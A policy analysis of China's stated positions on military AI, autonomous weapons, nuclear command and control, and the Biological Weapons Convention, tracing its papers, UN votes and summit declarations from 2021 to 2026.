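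The first two headings apply indivisible security to AI. A state with an absolute military advantage could attack without fearing retaliation, so other states would be safe only as long as it chose not to attack. This worry is reasonable, but the ministry never defines "absolute". If AI let one army find an enemy's mobile missile launchers in minutes instead of hours, the two sides would disagree about whether this was an ordinary improvement or a bid for absolute advantage. The demand also concerns what a government is seeking, which inspectors cannot check. And it constrains the leading country more than a country that is behind, which can copy every system the leader has without coming near an absolute advantage. By most accounts, China was behind in 2021.

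Headings three to six are mostly technical, and outsiders could in principle check some of them. For example, an inspector could ask to see the control that suspends a weapon or the training records of its operators. Tiered regulation, a familiar idea from civilian AI policy, would set stricter rules for software that picks targets than for software that schedules lorry repairs. But the ministry doesn't say what the tiers are or which weapons are "relevant". It also says that human control "must" exist, but in the same sentence asks only for efforts to ensure that a weapon can be suspended.

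The last two headings cover diplomacy and closely resemble the later priority 15, including its idea of a universal body and rules based on consensus.

### What changed in 2025

China restated its position twice in 2025. In April, it responded to a UN request for states' views with *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a Ministry of Foreign Affairs document. In November, the State Council Information Office included a short passage on military AI in its white paper on arms control.

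| Demand | December 2021 | April 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No absolute military advantage | Yes | Yes, and no undermining of others' "legitimate security interests" | No |
| No use of AI to pursue hegemony | Yes, nor to start a war | Yes, nor to launch an invasion | No |
| Weapons under human control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans able to suspend a weapon at any time | Countries must make efforts | No | No |
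| Self-restraint in research | Yes | No | No |
| Regulation by tiers | Yes | Yes, with testing by level of risk | No; a quality control system |
| International rules | A universal regime | Frameworks with broad participation | An inclusive mechanism and a framework |
| China's own forces | Not covered | Not covered | China joins no AI arms race |

The April text is closer to the GSI than the 2021 paper was. The ministry added language on other states' legitimate security interests and on giving security and development equal attention, both of which match the concept paper. It also added the slogan "people-centered approach in military applications of AI" and a reference to respect for human dignity and human rights. It proposed a system of testing and assessment based on risk levels, which is more concrete than anything in the 2021 paper, but also added a caution that risk measures should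 not hinder innovation.

The most important omission from the two later texts is the ability to suspend a weapon at any time, which was the closest the 2021 paper came to an engineering requirement. Both texts still refer to "human control", but that phrase is much looser. In some sense, it covers an officer who approves a mission and then has no further contact with the weapon.

The cuts may not be significant. Both 2025 texts cite the 2021 paper with approval, so China has not withdrawn any of it, and some cuts may have been made only for length. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), delivered to the First Committee in October, Chinese diplomats renewed China's call for countries to exercise restraint in developing AI weapons. They also called conventional arms control a key area for implementing the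 GSI.

The white paper's passage on military AI opens with the use of drone swarms, "intelligent weapon platforms" and AI-assisted systems in recent wars. It then says that people, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war, an idea Mao Zedong taught in the 1930s. China's State Council Information Office gives a reason for human control that the earlier papers did not: "to prevent unauthorized actions". This suggests a motive besides humanitarian concern. The Communist Party insists on commanding the army, so a weapon that acts without orders is a problem for the Party as well as for civilians. If so, China's interest in some form of human control is probably sincere.

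### The five features

At the CCW in April 2018, Chinese diplomats said they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they did not support a ban on developing them. A Chinese working paper from the same month proposed five features of such weapons, and China used them in a second paper in July 2022 to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. China wants states to prohibit the unacceptable kind. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, as long as humans keep control of it and can suspend it at any time, and its use respects humanitarian law.

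Loitering munitions are a good test of this definition because armies already use them in large numbers. One might be a small drone with a warhead that circles over countryside for an hour. Its software compares the camera feed with stored images of military vehicles, and when it finds a match, the drone dives without human approval. An operator watches on a screen and can call it back. The last column of the table covers the same drone after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

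| Feature | Meaning | Drone with recall | Drone with link jammed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lethality | It carries enough payload to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | No | Arguably |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No | Yes, in practice |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills regardless of conditions, setting or target | No, it looks for vehicles | No |
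| Evolution | It learns on its own and gains abilities beyond human expectations | No, its software is fixed | No |

The drone has one of the five features when its link is working and at most three when the link is jammed. China counts a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five, so its ban would not cover the drone in either case, even though the drone selects and attacks targets without further human action and is therefore an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense.

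The definition leaves much more than this outside the ban. The ban would not cover a thousand such drones released together, or a drone that hunts people instead of vehicles, so long as it could tell soldiers from civilians. Nor would it cover a weapon with no recall system that attacked only tanks. Even if that weapon killed indiscriminately, it would fall outside this ban as long as its software never learned, though humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. The ban covers only a machine that nobody can stop, that kills indiscriminately and that changes in ways its makers did not foresee. Such a machine would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, and it is hard to imagine a competent general ordering one.

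China describes its list as open, since the features are "not limited to" these five. This does little to widen the ban, because each extra condition makes the forbidden class smaller. Adding features would widen the ban only if any one of them were enough to forbid a weapon, but the definition would then be too broad, covering every bomb with enough explosive to kill.

A better defence relies on the "acceptable" category. Once jammed, the drone no longer meets China's own standard for that category, because nobody can suspend it. But it doesn't count as "unacceptable" either, and China has not said how the law should treat weapons that fall between the two categories. Many of the weapons that worry other governments do, because jamming is routine in modern war and is one of the main reasons for giving drones autonomy.

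The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban more autonomous weapons than China would. It wants states to prohibit those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those that target people, and to regulate the rest with limits on targets, duration and area. Under those rules, a drone that targets soldiers would be illegal, while one that targets vehicles would be legal within limits. China's two categories resemble this "two-tier approach" of prohibitions and regulations, which the UN Secretary-General also supports, but almost no weapons would fall into China's prohibited category.

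Arms control has sometimes begun with a narrow ban, and a 2016 Chinese paper cited the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model. States agreed to that protocol before the lasers had spread, but the weapon already existed. A Chinese state company was offering one for sale in 1995, and China later joined the protocol. By contrast, the ban that China now proposes would not require any army, including China's, to give up a weapon it has or is known to want.

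### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. These resolutions call for reports and consultations and urge the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to move ahead with its work, but they don't ban anything. The Assembly votes separately on military AI in general and on AI in nuclear command.

China abstained on resolution 78/241, which passed by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Resolution 79/62 passed by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), and set up a new forum under UN auspices. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, so China did not oppose it.

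The third resolution, 80/57, passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. China is not listed among the 164 states that voted in favour. However, the UN library's catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists China as one of twelve "additional sponsors", and it would be very odd for a sponsor to withhold its vote.

The catalogue note is almost certainly a mistake:

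- It cites the Assembly's 51st meeting, but the Assembly voted on the resolution at its 52nd.
- It also names Russia, which had voted against both earlier resolutions.
- Colombia, Mexico, the Philippines and Venezuela appear in it as additional sponsors, although all four had already co-sponsored the draft in the First Committee. Their names are in the list published in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), by the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty. China's is not.

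The note probably belongs to another resolution that the Assembly handled at the earlier meeting. China did not sponsor or vote for Resolution 80/57. It most likely abstained, given how close the text is to what China says it wants.

China's missing vote on the 2025 resolution is notable because its stated position is close to the resolution's wording. The resolution called on CCW members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". It dropped the consultations in New York that the 2024 resolution had created, a concession to states that want the subject kept in Geneva. Chinese diplomats had told the First Committee in October that the CCW was the most appropriate forum, and that China supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". The difference may be that the resolution treats negotiation as the next step, whereas China's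 Ministry of Foreign Affairs first wants consensus on how to characterise the weapons and what the rules should cover.

The First Committee passed another resolution in 2026. It received 163 yes votes, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, compared with 156 the previous year.

### What the CCW decided in 2026

China's condition that the time be "mature" came under pressure in 2026, when the mandate of the CCW's expert group expired. The mandate, which states agreed in November 2023, let the group formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" but, as Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out, did not require treaty negotiations. By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to start negotiating from the group's draft.

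The expert group finished its work in September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the group, announced that 128 states had reached consensus on a text (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The text was weaker than many of those states had wanted. Løvold, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), calls it heavily watered down and blames American and Russian edits.

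The CCW's review conference then met in Geneva in November to decide the next steps. Most states backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen supported a deadline of one year. Løvold describes how the proposal was weakened over the last two days. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" appeared in brackets as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody in the room seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

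States eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date. The agreement goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument, but the instrument's legal status is undecided and any member can still block it.

Løvold reports no Chinese objection, and it would be wrong to blame China for this result. The United States and Russia have long opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons, while China says it would eventually accept one. But the final days of talks took place behind closed doors, and Russia's refusal meant that China never had to show whether it would have accepted "negotiate" in 2026. The outcome also suits China's stated preferences very well, because the subject stays in the CCW, decisions require consensus, and the question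 of binding rules is postponed.

### "Intelligentised" warfare

Meanwhile, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is building the forces that such rules would govern. Chinese strategists describe modernisation as a move from "informatised" warfare, which depends on networks and data, to "intelligentised" warfare, which depends on AI and automation. At the Party congress in October 2022, Xi told the PLA to speed up development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces".

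Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, a brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, reviews the programme mainly through Chinese military journals and recent Western studies. The PLA has made 2035 a milestone for modernising its forces, with AI as one of the pillars. It wants to pursue informatisation and intelligentisation in parallel before its centenary in 2027. Work is under way on:

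- command systems that recommend decisions to officers
- software that selects targets and tracks moving ones in the air, at sea and in space
- uncrewed vehicles for land, air and underwater use
- robot dogs that run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek
- tools for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and war games

The PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and ground robots at the military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Their appearance in a parade does not prove that they work, and journal articles describe what officers hope for as much as what units have. Yuan concludes that China has not overtaken the United States in military AI but is narrowing the gap rapidly.

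None of this breaks the rules that China proposes. Few of the systems would come close to having the five features, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover the command software, which is not a weapon. Human control is the only Chinese demand that applies to this software, and the army's aims are in tension with the diplomats' language on it. PLA writers value AI because it shortens the cycle of observing, judging, deciding and acting, but the faster a system works, the less human approval means. If a system proposes a target every thirty seconds and an officer approves each one, the officer formally controls every strike but has no time to check the evidence and, after a hundred correct suggestions, little reason to try.

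Yuan cites several Chinese analysts who warn that AI shortens the time for decisions, reaches wrong judgements from thin or biased data, and is vulnerable to hacking. They add that neither side in a crisis could predict what the other's "black box" AI might do. These are good arguments for specific limits on command software, such as a minimum time for human review, but China's official papers propose no such limits.

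In the white paper, China's State Council Information Office answers the charge of hypocrisy by stating that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race with other countries". It says China instead advances its "military intelligence" (AI-equipped forces, not spying) according to its own defence needs and "global military revolution trends".

This argument has some merit. China isn't the leader in military AI, and American forces have given it reasons to hurry that its army would be negligent to ignore. Yuan cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran as a recent demonstration of what AI can do in war, and reports a Chinese fear that American AI could find China's missile launchers and so weaken its ability to retaliate.

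But the denial depends on a false distinction. If China sets its pace by global military trends, it is largely responding to the United States, whose planners are partly responding to China. Each can honestly say that it is only responding, which is the security dilemma again and how arms races usually work. The PLA's ambitions also suggest a race, since its writers speak of "overtaking on the curve", a racing metaphor for passing a stronger rival when the technology changes direction.

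## Declarations and votes on military AI and nuclear command

China's own papers on military AI are a poor guide to what it will accept from other governments, because China chose their wording. Between 2023 and 2026, other governments asked it to support six non-binding texts: three summit declarations and two General Assembly resolutions on military AI, and one resolution on nuclear command. China endorsed only the earliest declaration. It appears to have voted for both resolutions on military AI. It abstained on the nuclear command resolution, a year after Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

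| Date | Text | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | "Call to Action", The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| September 2024 | "Blueprint for Action", Seoul | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| November 2024 | Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| December 2024 | Resolution 79/239 on military AI | Probably yes | Yes |
| December 2025 | Resolution 80/58 on military AI | Almost certainly yes | No |
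| December 2025 | Resolution 80/23 on nuclear command | Abstained | No |
| February 2026 | "Pathways to Action", A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, outside the UN. The organisers draft a declaration in consultation with other governments, and each government then decides whether to endorse it. There is no vote, and a government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it but cannot stop others from doing so. In the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), it could block the text.

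In the short, modest declaration from The Hague, governments agreed to use military AI responsibly and in line with international law, and invited one another to draw up national strategies. More than 50 countries endorsed it, including China and the United States, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. China signed even though its delegate warned in his speech against seeking absolute military advantage through AI and asked governments to work through the UN. The summit closed five days before the Foreign Ministry released the GSI concept paper, so at that point Beijing saw no conflict between its own programme and a text from a NATO member.

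In Seoul in September 2024, the organisers asked for more. Their "Blueprint for Action" went into risk assessment, human control and confidence-building measures, and included a clause on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. More than 60 countries endorsed it. The United States did and China, which had sent a delegation, did not. Beijing does not appear to have explained why. The nuclear clause may have been the obstacle, though Xi accepted a narrower version of it two months later. (Some news reports run the first two summits together and give the impression that China endorsed neither declaration, which is wrong about The Hague.)

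Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed the "Pathways to Action" at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a report based on Reuters. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, including countries that joined later. For the first time, neither China nor the United States endorsed the document. Delegates told Reuters that disputes between Washington and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign anything.

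The document contains 20 principles. Governments affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command. They stress risk assessment, thorough testing and training for operators. They also agree to share information on how they oversee military AI, "where consistent with national security".

Most of this is close to what China had already proposed in 2021 and 2025, including human responsibility for weapons, operator training and testing by level of risk. Sharing information on national oversight is the main item with no clear Chinese precedent, and the national security exception would have let Beijing decide how much to share.

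Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. The ministry's account of his remarks, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, is full of GSI language. It includes Xi's 2014 security formula, a call to give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage", and support for rules based on broad consensus, with the UN playing its "due role". Li also said China would keep its military AI policy transparent. The account does not include a reason for refusing the declaration.

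Jin Liang, a journalist at *Beijing Daily*, the newspaper of the capital's Party committee, did offer reasons. He wrote that China found the idea of "responsible use" too vague and saw an ideological slant in some provisions. He also thought that the text did nothing to offset the lead of countries that had started early, and might lock in Western dominance at the expense of developing countries. He added that China was catching up and needed "strategic space" to develop and deploy its own systems. His reasons suggest how people near the Party think, but they are not a government statement.

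These reasons are also of uneven quality. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised the organisers, told Reuters that some governments hesitated because the policies had become more concrete, which is nearly the opposite of Jin's complaint about vagueness. The point about developing countries has some support, since many of those attending did not sign, but Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Pakistan and Senegal all did. The need for strategic space is the most believable reason. Jin attributes much the same motive to the United States, which he accuses of refusing limits to protect its lead and its freedom to deploy, but he treats it as a search for dominance there and as prudence in China's case.

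Jin and the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, both described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each power would be safer if all accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to do so. This is a fair defence of China's refusal in A Coruña, where the United States also refused, but a weaker one for Seoul, where the United States accepted the text and China did not.

### The UN resolutions on military AI

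The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the General Assembly, which adopted resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The United States voted for the resolution, and China probably did too. China responded to the request for views with a paper it sent to the UN in April 2025.

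The Assembly adopted a successor, resolution 80/58, on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. China almost certainly voted in favour. The United Nations' meeting record, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, lists every state that opposed the text or abstained, and China is not among them. China could in theory have been one of the 16 members that cast no vote, but its diplomats were voting that morning. They opposed a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament, and the record also lists China among the seven abstentions on autonomous weapons, which settles the doubt left by the UN library's catalogue.

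The United States had changed sides. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's explanation that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. He connects this opposition to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists seven delegations that explained their votes on the text, and China's is not among them.

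A yes vote committed China to very little. The Assembly urged governments to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, which RSIS reported were due in June 2026. Delegations were to share their views and discuss next steps, and the UN's disarmament office would then write a summary for the Assembly's autumn session. Governments did not have to agree on a text or report on their own armed forces.

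Some observers thought the new UN process had drawn governments away from REAIM. RSIS calls this misleading because the same two countries sponsored both and meant them to support each other. RSIS's argument is sound about the sponsors' intentions, but it doesn't show that other governments see the two as equivalent, and China's record suggests that China does not.

### What Biden and Xi agreed

In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment was easy to make, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine, and it did not require either government to disclose anything, change a system or admit an inspector. It still mattered because China had now accepted at the highest level that AI calls for a specific limit on nuclear forces.

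The limit covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose satellites detect flashes of heat over an enemy's missile field. One program classifies the flashes as launches, another predicts where the missiles will land, and a third ranks the possible responses. The leader has six minutes to decide and chooses to retaliate. Software then passes the order to the missile crews. The government has kept its promise because a human made the decision, even if the first program was wrong and the enemy had launched nothing.

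This danger predates modern AI. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. AI could make such a judgement harder. RSIS points out in a January 2026 paper on nuclear command that developers have very little real data to train these systems on, so a program that does well in simulations may fail in a crisis. An adversary could also corrupt the data. Officers under pressure may trust a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

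France and the United Kingdom have a broader policy than the one Biden and Xi announced, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". This would cover the warning software in the example if its output was critical to the decision. The General Assembly's demand, made a year after Lima, was broader still.

| Wording | Warning and advice | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order |
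| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden and Xi | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| France and the United Kingdom | Covered where critical | Covered | Covered where critical |
| Resolution 80/23 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### The vote on nuclear command

Mexico drafted UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the first that the Assembly has passed on AI in nuclear command. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear powers that have not yet done so to publish policies confirming this control and stating that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. It also asks them to inform other states about their measures, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". The preamble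 notes the agreement between Biden and Xi and urges others to make similar declarations.

Mexico had consulted other governments since July and softened the resolution, which created no new body and asked for no money. The text cited the Chinese president's promise with approval. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, six voted against (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and three abstained (China, India and Pakistan). China was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that did not vote against the resolution.

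Other governments explained their positions in some detail. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate called the initiative premature because states had no common definition of AI or of human control. He wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that Mexico had ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. Pakistan complained that the text did not account for differences in how nuclear powers manage their systems and what they disclose.

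India also abstained, and it explained its vote without revealing any secrets. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that humans would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. He added that the subject needed more discussion, that AI might improve command systems, and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

China's reasoning is much harder to establish. Its delegates did not mention Mexico's draft resolution when they explained their votes on 30 October 2025, the day before the committee voted, or on 3 November, when India, Japan and others discussed it. RSIS reports that China's reasoning was "similar" to that of the other nuclear powers, but does not quote it. Those powers gave different reasons, so China could have agreed with Russia that the resolution came too early, with the Western powers that it was one-sided, or with both.

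China came closest to an explanation on 30 October, when its delegate spoke about Japan's resolution on nuclear disarmament. He said that disarmament should proceed step by step, with "undiminished security for all", and that the states with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first. On transparency, he argued that nuclear powers differ in the size of their forces, their policies and their circumstances. He said other states should accept those differences and let each nuclear power decide what to disclose.

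This argument applies the GSI's principle to nuclear weapons. A state with a few hundred warheads may depend on its enemy not knowing where they are or how orders reach them. If every nuclear power disclosed the same facts, the smaller force would lose more protection than the larger one, so the larger power would gain security at the smaller one's expense. The argument is reasonable when a proposal would reveal where nuclear forces are or how they work.

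Complying with Mexico's text would have revealed neither. The Assembly left reporting to other states voluntary, as China had asked in the debate on Japan's resolution, and made an exception for national security. It also urged governments to publish a policy, which could be a few sentences long. China already publishes nuclear policy of this kind, including its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. For the new policy, China could have largely repeated what Xi had agreed to in Lima and extended it to the systems that inform and carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons.

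China may have objected to that extension, to the principle that states without nuclear weapons can tell those with them how to run their forces, or to both. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. The GSI gives China some justification, since its concept paper calls for dialogue among the nuclear-weapon states on preventing nuclear war. But that is hard to reconcile with the paper's demand elsewhere that all countries share in making the rules for AI.

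States without nuclear weapons also disagreed among themselves. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and benefits of AI. Switzerland voted yes but found the text weak on what human control requires in the nuclear field. Australia, an American ally, also voted yes, and welcomed the support for the commitments that China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made. Egypt's delegate was blunter, regretting that Mexico had given up much of its ambition in trying to win over the nuclear powers, which "still elected to turn their back".

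The Assembly put nuclear command on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session. Sun Xiaobo, who had led the Chinese delegation to the First Committee in 2025, opened China's case there on 8 October by calling for stronger multilateral arms control, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). His delegation had not supported Resolution 80/23, a modest multilateral arms control measure.

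### Why China supports some texts and not others

Chinese officials say that rules on military AI belong at the UN. This fits China's two apparent yes votes there and its refusals in Seoul and A Coruña. It may also fit China's support for the summit in The Hague in February 2023, because the UN then had no separate process on military AI to bypass. But China abstained on nuclear command at the UN, and its only commitment on that subject with another government was a bilateral one with the United States.

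Distrust of America's allies could also explain the refusals. The Netherlands and South Korea depend on American protection. Of the 45 governments on Spain's list, 24 belong to NATO, and Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea are also American allies. At the summit in The Hague, Washington launched a separate declaration on military AI, which China has not joined. The launch may have made REAIM look more like an American project by 2024. But the Netherlands and South Korea also wrote the UN resolutions that China supported, so distrust cannot fully explain the refusals.

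Procedure may explain the difference. At the UN, China can call for a separate vote on any paragraph it dislikes, and friendly states are present. At a summit, it can suggest changes, but the organisers decide what goes into the declaration. The GSI's hostility to closed groups only partly supports a complaint about summit procedure, because REAIM was open to China and Chinese diplomats attended.

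Nuclear secrecy explains the vote on resolution 80/23 well, since all nine nuclear-armed states acted similarly, but it cannot explain their positions at A Coruña. A commission of experts linked to REAIM had recommended a binding agreement on human control over nuclear decisions, but governments left it out of the A Coruña declaration, as RSIS notes. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom endorsed that declaration, although none had voted for the resolution on nuclear command two months earlier.

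The demands each text placed on China's own armed forces are a better guide to its choices. China supported the modest declaration in The Hague and two resolutions that led mainly to reports and meetings. In Lima, it made a promise that nobody can check. It stayed out when governments moved on to detailed practices in Seoul, information on national oversight in A Coruña, and published nuclear policy in New York. Only this explanation fits all seven cases, but it is easy to find a pattern in seven cases when China has explained so few of its choices.

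The United States under Biden endorsed the Seoul text with its more detailed demands, as did many smaller countries with advanced armed forces. Under Trump, it opposed both UN resolutions in 2025 and did not endorse the declaration in A Coruña. China's position on military AI hardly changed between Seoul and A Coruña, and China looks more cooperative than it did in 2024 mainly because the American position changed.

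## Biosecurity and the Biological Weapons Convention

Biosecurity means keeping dangerous organisms, and the knowledge needed to make them, away from people who would use them to do harm. Priority 14 of the GSI concept paper covers it in three short sentences. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for responsible research, encourages scientists and institutions to consult the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines "on a voluntary basis", and proposes joint work to make laboratories safer. Under priority 4, which covers the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the ministry offers cooperation and training but does not ask for inspections. China asks for much more in the BWC's own meetings, where it wants a binding protocol with verification, which it has never proposed for AI.

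### The Tianjin Guidelines

The Guidelines grew out of a model code of conduct for biologists, written by scholars at Tianjin University, that China and Pakistan submitted to the BWC's review conference in 2016. From January 2021 the university reworked the code with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering. The InterAcademy Partnership describes "close liaison" with the US State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*, an office of the State Department also supported the project, and more than 20 people from 15 countries took part in two online workshops. China's UN ambassador put the number of countries at 21 when he circulated the text to the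 General Assembly (Zhang's *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The network's steering committee had endorsed the Guidelines on 7 July (InterAcademy Partnership's *Certificate of Endorsement*, 2021).

The ten principles cover ethics, law, responsible conduct, research participants, management of the research process, training, publication, public engagement, the role of institutions and international cooperation. Suppose a team wants to find out which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread between mammals. Under the fifth principle, the scientists should consider biosecurity at every stage, and their institution should have an oversight system. Under the seventh, they and the journal should weigh benefit against harm before publishing. The principles do not specify whether the team should do the experiment, and they give no one the power to stop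 it.

There is little evidence that laboratories use the Guidelines. China's Foreign Ministry points out in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) that the World Health Organization (WHO) incorporated them into its guidance on responsible use of the life sciences. Officials at a Southeast Asian workshop in Guangzhou in November 2025 endorsed them as "a practical model", according to a ministry summary. Neither endorsement shows whether any laboratory has changed its rules, and there is no routine way to find out because the Guidelines have no reporting system.

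China has been more active on laboratory safety. It held workshops with Southeast Asian countries in 2024 and 2025, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology ran eight training workshops between 2017 and 2025 as part of China's offer to developing countries. The institute is an awkward choice of host because it is at the centre of the dispute over the origin of Covid-19.

### Why the convention has no inspectors

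The BWC has been in force since 1975 and has 189 parties, including China, which joined in 1984. Richard Guthrie's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) explains that the convention forbids everything relevant to biological weapons unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A state may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The rule also covers germs that nobody has discovered or designed yet, so new technology doesn't make it obsolete.

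Inspectors cannot tell what a facility is for by looking at its equipment. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, notes that the equipment and processes for making a medicine can also make a weapon. If staff at a vaccine plant grew anthrax last month in a fermenter, a large steel tank for growing bacteria, and then sterilised the tank, an inspector today would find it clean. Nuclear inspections are easier because a bomb needs kilograms of material that inspectors can weigh and trace, whereas a biological stockpile can be regrown from a few cells.

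The negotiators of 1972 left inspections out of the treaty, largely because the Soviet Union would not accept them. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The Soviet Union later ran a huge secret weapons programme in violation of the treaty, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992.

Governments spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended them.

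The argument about cheats is still serious, and Fluegel reports that a growing number of specialists think true verification may be impossible. Supporters of a protocol reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. Guthrie, for example, argues in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) that routine inspections give governments a reason to keep their declarations accurate and their laboratories in order. The two sides disagree more about how much confidence would justify the cost and intrusion of inspections than about what inspectors can find.

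Governments send in yearly reports on matters such as outbreaks, high-security laboratories and biodefence programmes. China has filed one every year since 1989, but the convention has no inspectors to check the reports. Guthrie's figures imply an annual budget of about two million dollars for the whole convention.

### What China asks for

In its November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office advocates negotiating "a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism". It also supports a dedicated global agency for biological arms control and biosecurity. The proposed agency resembles the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to factories. But the white paper mentions the agency in only one clause and does not cover whether it would have inspectors, who would pay for it, or how its work would fit with the WHO's.

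The demand for verification is much older than the GSI. China took part in the protocol talks and says it regretted their failure. Chinese officials have since linked verification to the GSI. CGTN reported that when the BWC review conference agreed in December 2022 to reopen the question of verification, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson welcomed the result and cited Xi's presentation of the initiative. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, opened with the GSI before telling the First Committee that a verification mechanism is the most effective way to ensure compliance.

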